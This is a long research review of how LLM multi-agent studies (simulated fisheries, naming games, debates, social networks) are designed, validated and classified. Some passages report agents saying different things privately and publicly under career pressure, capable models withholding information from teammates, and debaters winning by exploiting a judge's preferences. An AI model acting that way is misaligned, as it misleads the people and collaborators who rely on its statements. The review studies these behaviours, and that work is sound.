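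In these results, the phenomena shrink more often than they disappear or reverse, although the abstract of *The PIMMUR Principles* says they "often vanish or reverse". A third of the agents still believed the fake news, and the network pattern persisted. The reruns are good evidence that one line in a prompt can change the size of an effect, but much weaker evidence about people, because they compare two versions of a simulation. Real readers might believe the false story more often than the sceptical agents did, which would make the corrected experiment less realistic than the original.

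### One persona in three formats

In all five reruns, the researchers changed something that plausibly affects behaviour. Ye and colleagues instead changed details that shouldn't affect it, using a Prisoner's Dilemma that two agents play for ten rounds. In each round, both agents earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 points and the other earns none. The persona always described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but it was written as plain prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table.

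GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was written as a bullet list rather than prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher could therefore report that GPT-5.2 agents are cooperative or uncooperative depending on the persona's format. Testing a second model would be sensible, but it would not reveal the problem if that model were DeepSeek-V3.2.

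Other changes had smaller effects. Describing defection as exploitation made agents cooperate more, while most ways of presenting the history of play moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

The October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), measures how interaction affects this sensitivity. For GPT-5.2, cooperation between two agents fell from 98.2% with prose to 23.0% with the list. Against four simple programmed opponents, such as one that always cooperates, the same change of format changed cooperation by 27 points on average. So interaction between the agents nearly tripled the effect. A plausible reason is that the agents retaliate. If the format makes one agent defect early, the other sees it and defects too, whereas most of the programmed opponents don't respond.

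Interaction also enlarged the effect by 46 points for Claude and 29 for Gemini, but reduced it by about 9 for DeepSeek. In the follow-up, DeepSeek's largest difference between any two formats was 7.7 points, so it wasn't completely immune either. Testing agents one at a time therefore doesn't show how sensitive a group will be.

### An echo chamber with fixed opinions

The second simulation in both papers is a social network of 100 agents who disagree about whether governments should regulate advanced AI, and whose opinions never change. Over 15 rounds, the active agents see posts from their direct neighbours and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues then measured how much of the interaction was between agents on the same side.

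The share of interactions within a camp depended on the starting network. It was 46.2% in the version where neighbours were least alike, and 54.2% and 53.8% in two versions where they were somewhat more alike. A researcher who counts any share above half as an echo chamber would find one in the last two networks but not in the first. Whichever camp held the best-connected positions, the share stayed above half, ranging from 69.0% to 75.9%.

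The follow-up also varied the persona format. GPT-5.2 agents took the same kind of action in 99.7% of matched cases whether their personas were written as prose or bullet points, but they addressed the same target in only 55.1%. Prose personas led to more contact between camps and a less divided network. Counting only posts and replies would not have revealed these differences.

The two papers also report different effects for some of the settings. In the May paper, changing how often GPT-5.2 agents became active had no significant effect, and showing them more posts strengthened the echo chamber. In the October paper, how often agents became active mattered for all four models, while the number of posts had no significant effect for GPT-5.2. Findings about which settings matter can therefore change between studies, even within one research group.

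### How much checking a claim needs

Nobody can test every combination of model, format, memory and network. Ye and colleagues propose more checking for stronger or more consequential claims. An exploratory study of the lake, which might suggest that monthly meetings are worth investigating, would need only a few different prompts, random seeds and models. A claim that meetings work *because* they let fishers shame one another would also need tests of the personas, memory and conversation rules. Advice to a fisheries ministry would need the most checking, since people could lose their income if it were wrong.

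A result that changes with the simulation's setup may still be informative. If meetings work in a village of neighbours but not in one of strangers, that may be a finding about where meetings work, much as the starting network limits the echo chamber. If they work only when the personas are written in prose, the result depends on the implementation. The October paper calls the first outcome "scope-limited" and the second "implementation-sensitive", and recommends that researchers decide beforehand which changes should matter to their claim.

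This rule is sensible, but passing the checks isn't enough. Stability across designs rules out accidents of layout and wording. Models could still produce the same quota in every format because they all learned it from the same textbook.

### The dispute over the naming game

A dispute about whether language models can form their own conventions centres on the possibility that they share a memory. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a naming game, in which players try to choose the same arbitrary name. In the main version, 24 agents meet in random pairs, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain points if their letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees its own last five encounters, and the prompt never mentions a wider population.

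Populations of all four models tested came to use a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also did. The letter varied between runs, though groups settled on some letters more often than others.

Some of this favouritism came directly from training. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations settled on A because individual agents already preferred it. But favourites also appeared when agents' first choices showed no significant preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this in a game with two letters, M and Q. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, these figures would be equal. The difference appears only after a couple of encounters, and later encounters reinforce it.

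*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises two objections. (Törnberg also co-wrote the review on validation.) One is that the program's own code makes agreement likely, because after a match it cuts an agent's list of names down to the one that worked. The other, more general objection is data leakage, meaning that the test or its answer was already in a model's training data. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's rules and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, also predicted the ending. Agents would produce the same data whether they invented a convention or followed descriptions of conventions in their training text.

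In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the rule about names as a standard part of the game. They argue that it explains how a pair comes to agree, but not how a population does. Suppose that Ann and Ben match on F while Cat and Dan match on J. If all four stick to what worked, Ann and Cat will fail to match every time they meet. Yet the models, when asked, recommend sticking to what worked. When the researchers repeated the questioning, every model also assumed that it was playing with one partner, not in a population. An agent that rigidly followed its own advice would delay the consensus that it is allegedly copying from the literature.

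The reply also cites results that recall of a known outcome would not predict. A committed minority that always used another letter could convert everyone else once it was large enough. Some populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned an established letter for a stronger one without any such minority.

The reply deals well with the idea that the agents recite a known ending, but less well with the idea that their strategy comes from training. In the two-letter game, agents kept a letter after a first success 99.4% of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3% of the time. A model could easily have learned to "keep what works, drop what fails" from papers on game theory, or from almost anything else people write. But this strategy doesn't determine which letter becomes the convention, and no agent's instructions specify it. The convention therefore still counts as emergent behaviour under the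 definition in the first section.

Asking a model whether it recognises a game also doesn't show that it uses the knowledge while playing. The friendship experiment gives better evidence of such use, because agents there cited Heider's theory in the reasoning behind their choices.

Another approach is to remove cues that the agents might recognise. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a naming game in which 24 GPT-4o agents settled on one name even without explicit rewards. Without payoffs, the prompt looks less like a textbook coordination game. The study also raises luck as a third explanation, in which one name gets ahead through random sampling and then spreads because the agents tend to adapt to one another. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on old texts, since these models shouldn't know about experiments devised later, though they are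 still small.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) offers tests that don't depend on what is inside the model. Under its definition, a shared behaviour is a norm only if agents maintain it by rewarding or punishing one another, and if similar groups can end up with different behaviours. Researchers can test the first condition by removing the agents' means of affecting one another and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. If it persists and the group never enforced it, the agents may have learned it in training. Researchers can test the second by running the game again to see whether another group settles on a different letter.

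The naming game does well on the last of these, since different letters win in different runs. Its rewards are more of a problem because the prompt states them as points. Anagnou and Salge argue that an experiment with the stakes written into the prompt can't show what language models would enforce by themselves. A population that converges without rewards may have a shared habit rather than a norm.

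The two sides partly defend different claims. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and their evidence that groups of language models can settle on an arbitrary convention is fairly strong. Barrie and Törnberg are most persuasive about simulations that claim to rediscover a known pattern of human society, where the model may have read the original study. The naming game was a good way to avoid this problem because the literature doesn't show which letter will win.

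### The case for simulating anyway

In *LLM social simulations are a promising research method* (2025), Anthis, Liu and colleagues argue that the method's problems, such as too little variety among simulated people and a tendency to please the questioner, are tractable, and that simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies. This claim is modest and reasonable. A team could try twenty kinds of village meeting on simulated fishers, then test the two most promising with real fishers. If the simulation misled them, the field trial would expose the mistake, and they would lose the cost of the trial.

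The argument is weaker when no trial will follow. It also depends on the simulation ranking the options better than chance, which a team can check only by also testing some of the rejected options.

Another defence is that every method has such weaknesses. Survey answers depend on wording, and older agent-based models depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues accept this but argue that other fields have developed routine checks for theirs, and that simulation with language models needs them too. Even data leakage has a human counterpart, since Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games. But a researcher can recruit people who have never studied economics, whereas every copy of a model has had the same training.

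### Writing down what was done

All these checks require knowing exactly how a simulation worked, but published papers often don't give enough detail. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) extends ODD, the usual format for describing agent-based models. ODD has a place for agents' rules, but none for a prompt that software rebuilds at every step. The extension adds five blocks, covering the agent's architecture, its persona, the model and its settings, each call to the model, and validation. The block on calls covers details that papers seldom include, such as what the program does when it can't interpret a reply.

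Downes and colleagues tested how much such details matter by rebuilding the two-letter naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original prompt has the model predict a player's next move as an outside observer. With that wording, 7 of 20 populations settled on M. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, all 20 did, and about three times faster. The original paper states the instruction, but someone rebuilding the game could easily overlook it. Five other choices, including the layout of the memory, made no detectable difference, although 20 runs per version were enough to detect only large effects. The rebuilt game used a different model and settings, so it doesn't show that the original result was equally sensitive to the wording.

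They also reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main call to the model. The papers omitted or only partly reported 77% of the details about how their programs build prompts and interpret replies. Papers that drew conclusions for policy scored lower on how fully they specified these calls than papers about mechanisms did (0.72 against 1.00 out of 2). If this difference holds up, policy claims, which most need checking, are also the hardest to check. However, the sample is small, one person did all the scoring, and policy simulations tend to be more complicated, which may explain some of the difference.

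Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, start with the software. They separate a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation, so that researchers can change one part and keep the others fixed. A study file records the question, the hypotheses, the predictions and what would count against them, along with each run. In one test, they asked why simulated social media posts sound so alike. Using GPT-4o instead of the smaller GPT-4o mini made the posts more varied, but rewording the instruction for posting changed the variety between agents even more. In a program that didn't separate the prompt from the model, a researcher might have credited GPT-4o for the added variety.

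Either format could let a second team rebuild the simulated village and check whether the quota emerges again, though Downes and colleagues have yet to test whether their format makes this easier. Neither format can show that simulated fishers behave like real ones.

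## Systems that fit more than one category

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, whose fishery closely resembles the simulated fishing village and follows the rules of the lake in the first section. The main addition is that the lake collapses permanently if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. Each agent's reward is its own catch. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

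### A fishery with a score

Piatti and colleagues measured how many of twelve months the resource survived, how often it lasted the full year, and how large and equal the catches were. They also ran two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about pollution. Five agents that share well can each take 120 tonnes in a year. The weakest models exhausted the resource in the first month, leaving each agent with 20 tonnes on average. With GPT-4o, the best model tested, the resource lasted the year in 53.3% of runs. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

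Piatti and colleagues call GovSim both a benchmark and a simulation platform, and both descriptions fit. It ranks models by survival rate, as a benchmark would, but it also shows how a group of agents behaves under different conditions. For example, communication reduced over-use by 21%, and adding a greedy newcomer to a settled community of four cut the survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%. GovSim isn't a collaboration, because each agent keeps what it takes. The researchers also wrote the instructions so that they wouldn't push agents toward cooperation or greed.

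*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark both to compare models and to study group behavior. Curvo and colleagues reran it with old and new models, then put a strong model and a weak one in the same village. They found that the strong model could lead the weak one to behave more sustainably, an effect that testing and ranking the models separately could not have shown.

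Later work has separated the two uses further. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed the discussion from GovSim and used it to test a way of coordinating without messages, in which each agent works out its own part from its role and the situation that all of them can see. In this use, an empty lake means that the coordination method failed. The total catch was 400, compared with 207 when the agents tried to predict one another.

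In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. Each agent needed seven tonnes a month to stay in the game. In one version, the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28 tonnes a month, while five agents needed 35. Unless they had savings to draw on, someone had to leave or starve. Almost every group failed in this version, with or without laws, and Rehm studied how they failed. The agents often drafted laws to exile a member and then voted the laws down.

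### Role-play as a test

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) puts two agents in a social scene and gives each a character and a private goal. In one scene, a chair is for sale at $100, and the buyer's goal is to pay $80 while the seller's is to get $90. The agents have up to 20 turns to talk, gesture or act. The 90 scenes each have five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks. Afterwards, people or GPT-4 score each agent on seven dimensions, including whether it reached its goal, how believable it was and what happened to the relationship.

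These scores can conflict. If a proud, stubborn seller refuses to go below $90 and the buyer walks away, both agents have failed to reach their goals, but they may have done exactly what those characters would do. The SOTOPIA prompt reproduced in *Socio-Foundation* (2026) tells the agent to do its best to achieve its goal while staying in character and keeping the conversation natural and realistic. Which of these matters more depends on why SOTOPIA is being used. *SAVOIR* (2026) trains agents in social skills and treats goal completion as the primary measure. *Socio-Foundation* uses SOTOPIA to test how well models simulate individuals, so a realistic failure to reach the goal should count as a success.

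The original SOTOPIA study mostly compares models with one another and with people. On the hardest scenes, GPT-4 reached its goals less often than people did. I would therefore call SOTOPIA a test of models that uses simulation as its method.

It doesn't fit any of the three kinds exactly, because the main result is how well each model did, rather than what the pair achieved together or how the pair behaved. Each model's performance is also hard to isolate because weak agents make their conversation partners perform worse, as van Duijn and colleagues note.

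The scoring also suits the test better than the simulation. Zhou and colleagues found GPT-4 most usable as a substitute for human judges on goals, finances and relationships, but those dimensions don't include believability, which matters most for a simulation.

### Games with hidden roles

The surveys place the party game Werewolf in several categories, and related games are also hard to assign to just one. Van Duijn and colleagues describe MAgIC, a benchmark that includes Undercover and Chameleon. In Undercover, one player receives a slightly different secret word from everyone else, and in Chameleon, one player receives no word. The players give clues and then vote on who is the odd one out. MAgIC combines these games with others, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, to score models on seven abilities, including deception and cooperation.

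Discussion in Werewolf resembles an adversarial debate, because some players lie about a fact and others have to work out the truth. But there is no independent judge, and the liars vote too. If two of seven players are werewolves, they need to persuade only two villagers for a majority.

The usual score, the win rate, is hard to interpret when one model plays both sides. If the villagers win 60% of games and the werewolves win 40%, a better model might lie better and also detect lies better, leaving both figures unchanged. Researchers who want to compare models should therefore keep the opponents fixed. Those who want to see how suspicion spreads through a group may prefer identical players, and they can also learn from games in which the village votes out an innocent player.

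### Companies and societies in name

ChatDev, one of the software teams styled as companies, divides design, coding and testing into short conversations between an instructor and an assistant. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the assistant asks for more details before it responds, which makes each step more reliable. Researchers judge such teams by the programs they produce, so these are collaborations. The job titles are part of the method. If "agent 1" and "agent 2" wrote equally good software, ChatDev could drop the titles with little loss, but a study of how rank affects colleagues would still need them.

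Researchers can also observe how agents behave in a team built to complete tasks. In AgentVerse, which recruits expert agents for each problem, some agents volunteered to help others, some conformed when criticised, and a few acted destructively. Nobody designed these behaviours, but AgentVerse would count as a simulation only if someone studied them as more than side effects.

The "machine society" of Zhang and colleagues, which Zhang and Deng (2024) summarise in *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents*, is harder to classify. Groups of three agents, each overconfident or easy-going, solved mathematical problems, answered exam questions and judged whether chess moves were valid. In each of three rounds, all the agents either debated or reflected, which gives the study's eight strategies (2³ = 8).

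The order of the rounds greatly affected the scores. On the exam questions, three overconfident agents scored 66.4% when they debated twice and then reflected, but 37.6% when they reflected before debating twice. Personality had little effect, perhaps because even the supposedly overconfident agents tended to be easy-going. The name, the personalities and the reported conformity suggest a simulation, but the system is scored like a debate.

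### A debate with nothing to win

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss a promotion, a political endorsement or a manuscript submission. The prompts gave each agent a role but didn't tell it to agree, persuade or win. At each turn, the agent gave a confidential answer that its partner never saw, then made a public statement.

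Across ten models, the two answers took different sides about 3% of the time in the basic version. When the researchers gave one agent a reason to avoid disagreeing openly, such as a risk to its career, that agent's answers took different sides about 40% of the time. The figure was 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues say they use "debate" in a weak sense, for a structured exchange about a choice between two options. The study has no correct choice, vote or judge, so it fits neither form of debate. It is closest to a simulation, although the main measure describes one agent rather than the pair. That agent speaks first, so on its opening turn it can react only to a description of its partner. Comparing that turn with later ones would show how much the conversation adds to the effect of the description.

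The model writes both answers for a stated audience, so the researchers don't treat the confidential one as its real opinion. They found that its answers change with the audience.

### A network that nobody designed as an experiment

Moltbook, the social network for agents, is a multi-agent system, but nobody set it up to answer a research question or chose a measure in advance. Its posts become evidence only when someone analyses them, and they can then support claims about how these agents behave toward one another.

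The word "simulation" fits awkwardly because the agents are really posting on a network, not standing in for anyone. The definition in the first section still applies, since the group's behaviour would be the result. But studying these agents is more like fieldwork than an experiment, because a researcher can't run the same week again or remove the agent that started a rumour. An agent's owner may also have sent it there to do a job, so some threads could contain collaborations and others arguments.

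### One equation for votes, debates and opinions

One model might describe several of these systems if they share so many mechanisms. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that answered two-option questions about either mathematical problems or political statements. Over eight rounds, each agent read messages from its connections, sorted into friendly and unfriendly ones, and answered again.

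El and colleagues borrowed their model from the physics of magnets, where each atom tends to align with its neighbours. In its simplest form, the probability that agent i answers +1 in the next round is

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the current answer of agent j, either +1 or −1. Jᵢⱼ is 1 for a friendly connection, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none. β is the strength of social influence, gᵢ is agent i's own leaning, and σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) turns the total into a probability.

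Suppose β is 1 and an agent leans slightly toward −1, with g = −0.5. It is connected to three friendly agents, two of which answer +1 and one −1. The total is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives the agent a 62% chance of answering +1. If one of the agents that answered +1 is unfriendly instead, the total becomes −1.5 and the chance falls to 18%.

A version with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly connections predicted the agents' next answers with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, on a scale where copying the previous answer scores 50%. By changing the settings, one can get close to several familiar systems:

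| Setting | What it resembles |
|---|---|
| No messages, and a vote on the first answers | Ensemble with a majority vote |
| All connections friendly, question with a right answer | Aggregated debate |
| Some connections unfriendly | Debate with critics told to disagree, as in MAD |
| Political statements | Opinion dynamics |

El and colleagues point out most of these similarities but don't test the systems themselves. They compare self-consistency, a majority vote over several samples from one model, to agents that each reread their own last answer. This comparison is loose, because rereading is closer to self-reflection. Self-consistency is more like a vote taken before the agents exchange any messages. The equation has no payoffs, judge or division of labour, so it doesn't cover a software team or a contest before a judge.

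Within those limits, the results depended on the question. On mathematics, groups moved from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. In all four models, friendly agents with the right answer had more influence than friendly agents with the wrong one, an effect that Choi and colleagues' model of debate leaves out. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right. Researchers can use an answer key to tell whether a change of majority is an improvement in mathematics, but they can only describe such a change on political statements. El and colleagues warn against assuming that groups of people would drift the same way.

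### The argument from purpose

These cases suggest that collaboration, debate and simulation studies differ in the claims they support. The same architecture can serve all three purposes, but the result that would refute a study depends on its purpose. A study's category therefore depends on its purpose rather than its architecture.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the premise about architecture. The researchers added the same kinds of statements about relationships, such as how far the agents trust one another, to GovSim and to debates. Positive relationships generally sustained the lake's fish stock better than negative ones, and they produced more agreement on questions of opinion. On exam questions, entirely positive relationships usually led to lower accuracy than no statement at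 all. Agreement therefore helped the agents in GovSim but often hurt exam scores, while in the opinion debates it was simply an outcome.

For the premise about refutation, consider three claims about the lake:

| Claim | Kind | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a shared payoff catch more fish over a year if they can talk | Collaboration | Silent agents catch as much |
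| Discussion makes the group's answer about the quota more accurate | Aggregated debate | A vote before the discussion is right as often |
| Agents that fish for themselves settle on a quota unprompted | Simulation | A line in the prompt turns out to have asked for restraint |

The conclusion also depends on assuming that a classification should help readers know what evidence to look for. A programmer choosing software could reasonably sort the same systems by architecture instead.

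"Purpose" also has to mean the claim that the evidence bears on, even if the paper's title suggests a different one. In *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system whose agents, like people, switch between cooperating and competing. They test the system on court debates, medical questions and open conversation. Their measures include the accuracy of the medical answers and how often an agent contradicts its persona. Consistent personas are at least relevant to a simulation, but accurate medical answers don't show that real doctors confer in this way. Most of this evidence supports a claim about collaboration.

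### Three objections

A system's payoffs can rule out a category regardless of what the researchers want. Collaboration requires a shared goal, and adversarial debate requires opposing answers. Five agents that each fish a lake for their own gain are therefore not collaborating, even if the researchers want the lake to stay full. But payoffs don't always determine which of the remaining categories fits. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* shared a goal, but the main finding was that several capable models withheld information, so the study was about their behaviour.

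A single study can also make several claims, as Zhang and Deng do about accuracy and conformity. Each claim needs to be classified separately, because either can fail without the other. Debate does not raise accuracy if a vote on the agents' first answers is just as accurate. To show that agents conform, a study must find that they change their answers more often than they would with no peers to follow. The rounds of reflection could provide that comparison. The drawback of classifying by claim is that some papers no longer have a single label.

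The most serious objection is that researchers can choose a purpose after seeing the results. If a team of agents that was supposed to manage the lake empties it, the researchers can present the run as a simulation of overfishing. No result could then count against their claim. The design offers some protection, since a researcher who wanted to show that agents can feed everyone would not choose Rehm's shrinking lake, but stating the claim before the run protects better.

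Rehm also shows how to test a pattern that turns up late by collecting new data that could refute it. In the runs with the shrinking lake, laws that could exile a member passed 34.1% of the time when the preview showed nobody being removed, and 6.2% when it named someone. Because these laws also differed in other ways, Rehm took one law, varied when the removal would happen, and collected new votes. The law passed 55% of the time when the removal lay in the future and 8% when the preview named an immediate victim.

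### Four questions for classifying a study

To classify a study, pick one of its claims and ask:

1. Is there a correct or best outcome that someone could specify before the run?
2. Do the agents share it as their goal?
3. Is disagreement the means of reaching it?
4. Would a failed task still be a finding?

The last question takes priority. If a failed task would still be a finding, the claim belongs to a simulation, or to a test of models if the finding is a ranking. If not, and the agents work by disagreeing, the study is a debate. The debate is aggregated if the agents share the goal of reaching the right answer, and adversarial if they defend opposing answers before a judge. If the agents share a goal and don't need to disagree, the study is a collaboration. If a study has no best outcome and failure would teach nothing, it has not yet made a testable claim.

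The part of Zhang and colleagues' study that supports their claim about accuracy is an aggregated debate. The exam questions have correct answers, no agent gains when another is wrong, and the strategies that did well relied on debate. If debating had not raised the scores, the method would have failed. The part that supports their claim about conformity is a simulation, because it can succeed even when the agents answer incorrectly. Three agents that all follow a wrong majority fail the exam question but still provide evidence of conformity.

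Werewolf has a correct outcome, which is to identify the werewolves, but only the villagers try to reach it, and the werewolves argue to prevent it. How to classify a study of the game, and how to interpret a game the villagers lose, depends on what the researchers want to learn. If they are tracing how a false accusation spreads, the study is a simulation and the loss is a finding. If they are comparing how often two models win as villagers against the same werewolves, the study is a test of models. If they are testing whether a new way of running the discussion helps villagers find the werewolves, the loss counts against the method, and the study is closest to an adversarial debate in which the werewolves also vote on the verdict.

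## Evaluating one kind of system by the standards of another

Suppose each of the five agents on the lake takes 12 tonnes of fish a month. The lake starts with 100 tonnes, so they take 60 and leave 40, which doubles to 80. They take 60 again and leave 20, which doubles to 40. In the third month they take all 40 tonnes, and the lake stays empty.

If this was a collaboration, the measure is the team's catch of 160 tonnes, about a quarter of the 650 it could have caught in a year by taking 50 a month for eleven months and emptying the lake in the twelfth. If the agents were debating how much each of them can safely take, their answer of 12 is wrong and should have been 10. If this was a simulation, the collapse is the finding, and the researchers would want to know whether the lake also collapses in other runs and, if they are interested in people, whether real fishers would do the same.

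Small changes in the catch show how little these scores have in common. If each agent takes 9 tonnes a month, the lake refills every month and the agents catch 540 tonnes in a year. If each takes 11, they empty the lake in the fourth month, after catching 195 tonnes in total. In a debate, 9 and 11 would be scored as equally wrong, although the village would be fed at 9 and ruined at 11. The correct answer, 10, isn't the team's best plan either, because a year at that rate yields 600 tonnes and the team could catch more.

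GovSim, the fishery simulation with nearly the same rules, measures efficiency against a total catch of 600 tonnes, and catching more than that does not raise the score. Piatti and colleagues wanted to know whether agents can sustain a resource, so it makes sense not to reward a group for emptying the lake in the last month. A manager who cared only about the total catch would measure against 650 tonnes, which includes the extra fish from emptying the lake.

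### Baselines and units

The table compares the kinds of study, with Γ again standing for collaboration gain.

| | Collaboration | Aggregated debate | Adversarial debate | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A finished task | The group's answer | A judge's verdict | A pattern in the group's behaviour |
| Baseline | The best single agent with the same budget | A majority vote with the same budget | The same judge without the debate | The same agents without the interaction, and people if the claim is about people |
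| Metric | Task score, cost, Γ | Accuracy | The judge's accuracy | Size and stability of the pattern, and its match with human data where relevant |
| Unit of analysis | Task | Question | Question | Whole run |
| Typical false conclusion | Teamwork raised the score, when extra computation did | Discussion corrected the errors, when a vote would have | Debate makes the judge reliable, when it only beat a misleading adviser | People would do this, when the prompt or the training produced it |

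A baseline that suits one kind of system can be useless for another. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compares two-agent teams with a single agent that gets one chance to revise its answer, because every message from a partner gives a team member another pass over the problem. This is a fair test of a team. For a simulated village of five fishers, the equivalent baseline would be one model writing a story about them, probably with far fewer tokens. The story might end the same way as the simulation, but it would contain no interaction between agents to study.

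The unit of analysis matters most when researchers work out how certain a result is. GovSim's result about the greedy newcomer, for example, rests on a full year of survival in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The agents in a run react to one another, so one greedy catch in the second month can affect every catch after it. Treating the hundreds of catches as separate observations, as someone used to scoring exam questions might, would therefore make the margin of error look much too small. Yuan and colleagues, who used GovSim to test a method of coordination, played 50 games instead of five in each of its three scenarios, which allows much firmer comparisons.

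### Agreement

A team that settles on a plan after one round has more tokens left for the work, and some tasks can't succeed without agreement. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that each hold part of the information, counts a task as solved only if every agent submits the correct answer. If only four of five agents are right, the group fails, though the same result would count as a success in a debate decided by majority vote. Both rules are reasonable, because one wrong agent can do damage if all five have to act on the answer, but not if the group only reports the majority answer.

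Quick agreement in a debate can be a sign of the blind conformity that Wu and colleagues try to prevent, but in a simulation that conformity is part of what researchers study. A researcher studying how a simulated fishing village agrees on a quota, for example, would record which fisher gave in first and what the others had just said.

Remedies for conformity therefore don't carry over from debates to simulations. Wu and colleagues train a system to choose which peers each agent reads and to adjust how random each agent's output is, rewarding it for correct final answers. In a simulated village, this system would act as a hidden moderator, so researchers would be studying a moderated village even if they didn't intend to.

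### Instructions about how to behave

Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, with the sustainable amount to take and a warning that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more. The resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 tonnes or the equivalent.

Adding the sentence is easy and effective engineering for a team that has to feed a village. In a study of whether agents can discover a quota by themselves, it would invalidate the result, because the sentence nearly gives the quota. Piatti and colleagues avoid this mistake by presenting the sentence as an intervention, inspired by the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But their test doesn't show whether the agents needed the moral reasoning or only the number. The number could have been enough, since models asked to choose a catch in isolation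 picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

In another example, the telephone game in the PIMMUR audit asks agents to be accurate. That instruction would be useful in a pipeline where one agent hands a specification to the next, but it distorts a study of how rumours change as they spread.

*The PIMMUR Principles* requires minimal control, meaning that prompts shouldn't steer agents. Across all simulations, 46.7% met this requirement, but two groups of studies met it much less often. The auditors could code 17 of the 18 studies of persuasion and debate, and one of them (5.9%) met it. They could code 18 of the 22 studies of collaboration and the division of labour, and five (27.8%) met it.

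These studies make claims about society, such as whether a conversation can persuade someone to eat less meat or how a team's structure affects a search-and-rescue mission. The audit excluded benchmarks for coding, mathematics and tool use, so the two figures don't show that software teams or debates over exam questions have bad prompts. One plausible reason for the low rates is that designers carry over habits from those systems. They have to tell a debater to argue and a team member to help, and it takes only a few more words to tell them how the conversation should turn out.

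The figure for debate is based on very few studies, and the verdicts on those studies varied among the six language models that judged the prompts. Approval rates for the persuasion and debate studies ranged from 5.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 82.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Gemini's verdicts matched human ones least well across the audit, and the two models that matched them best approved 11.8% and 17.6%. The true rate may be somewhat higher than 5.9%, but it is probably still low.

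### The scoring rule

A team should normally know the grading criteria. If the grader of a report checks every figure against its source, the agents can do the same before they submit it, and hiding the rule would only waste their effort. In an aggregated debate, it does no harm to tell the agents that only the correctness of the final answer counts. Telling an adversarial debater how it will be judged is riskier, because if it knows that the judge favours long criticisms, it can win by writing them.

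Simulated fishers need to be told that they keep what they catch, because that is a fact about their world. It would violate the PIMMUR requirement of unawareness to also tell them that the researchers are measuring how long the lake survives or how equally the agents share it.

This distinction can be hard to maintain. Suppose researchers state in the prompt that the count stops after twelve months. A team needs that information to reach 650 tonnes. In a simulated village, it gives every fisher a reason to empty the lake in the last month, and perhaps a little earlier to get ahead of the others, although a real village has no last month. The researchers might then report that the fishers became greedy near the end, when the stated time limit had caused the behavior.

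The wording of a question can also reveal to the agents what the researchers are measuring. In the friendship experiment that the PIMMUR team reran, the original prompt asked each agent whether its new opinion of another would be "negative or positive". The team changed the design step by step. Making the agents interact had almost no effect by itself on the share of trios that ended up balanced. That share fell by 14 percentage points when the agents also had distinct personalities, and by 26 when the team also hid the theory from them.

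### Human-like error

If one member of a fishing team misjudges the stock, the designer will want to fix the fault. In a debate, a misjudgement makes a wrong answer more likely. A simulation of a human village, however, may need fishers who misjudge the stock, forget promises or hold grudges, because people do these things and a village without such faults might keep to its quota too easily.

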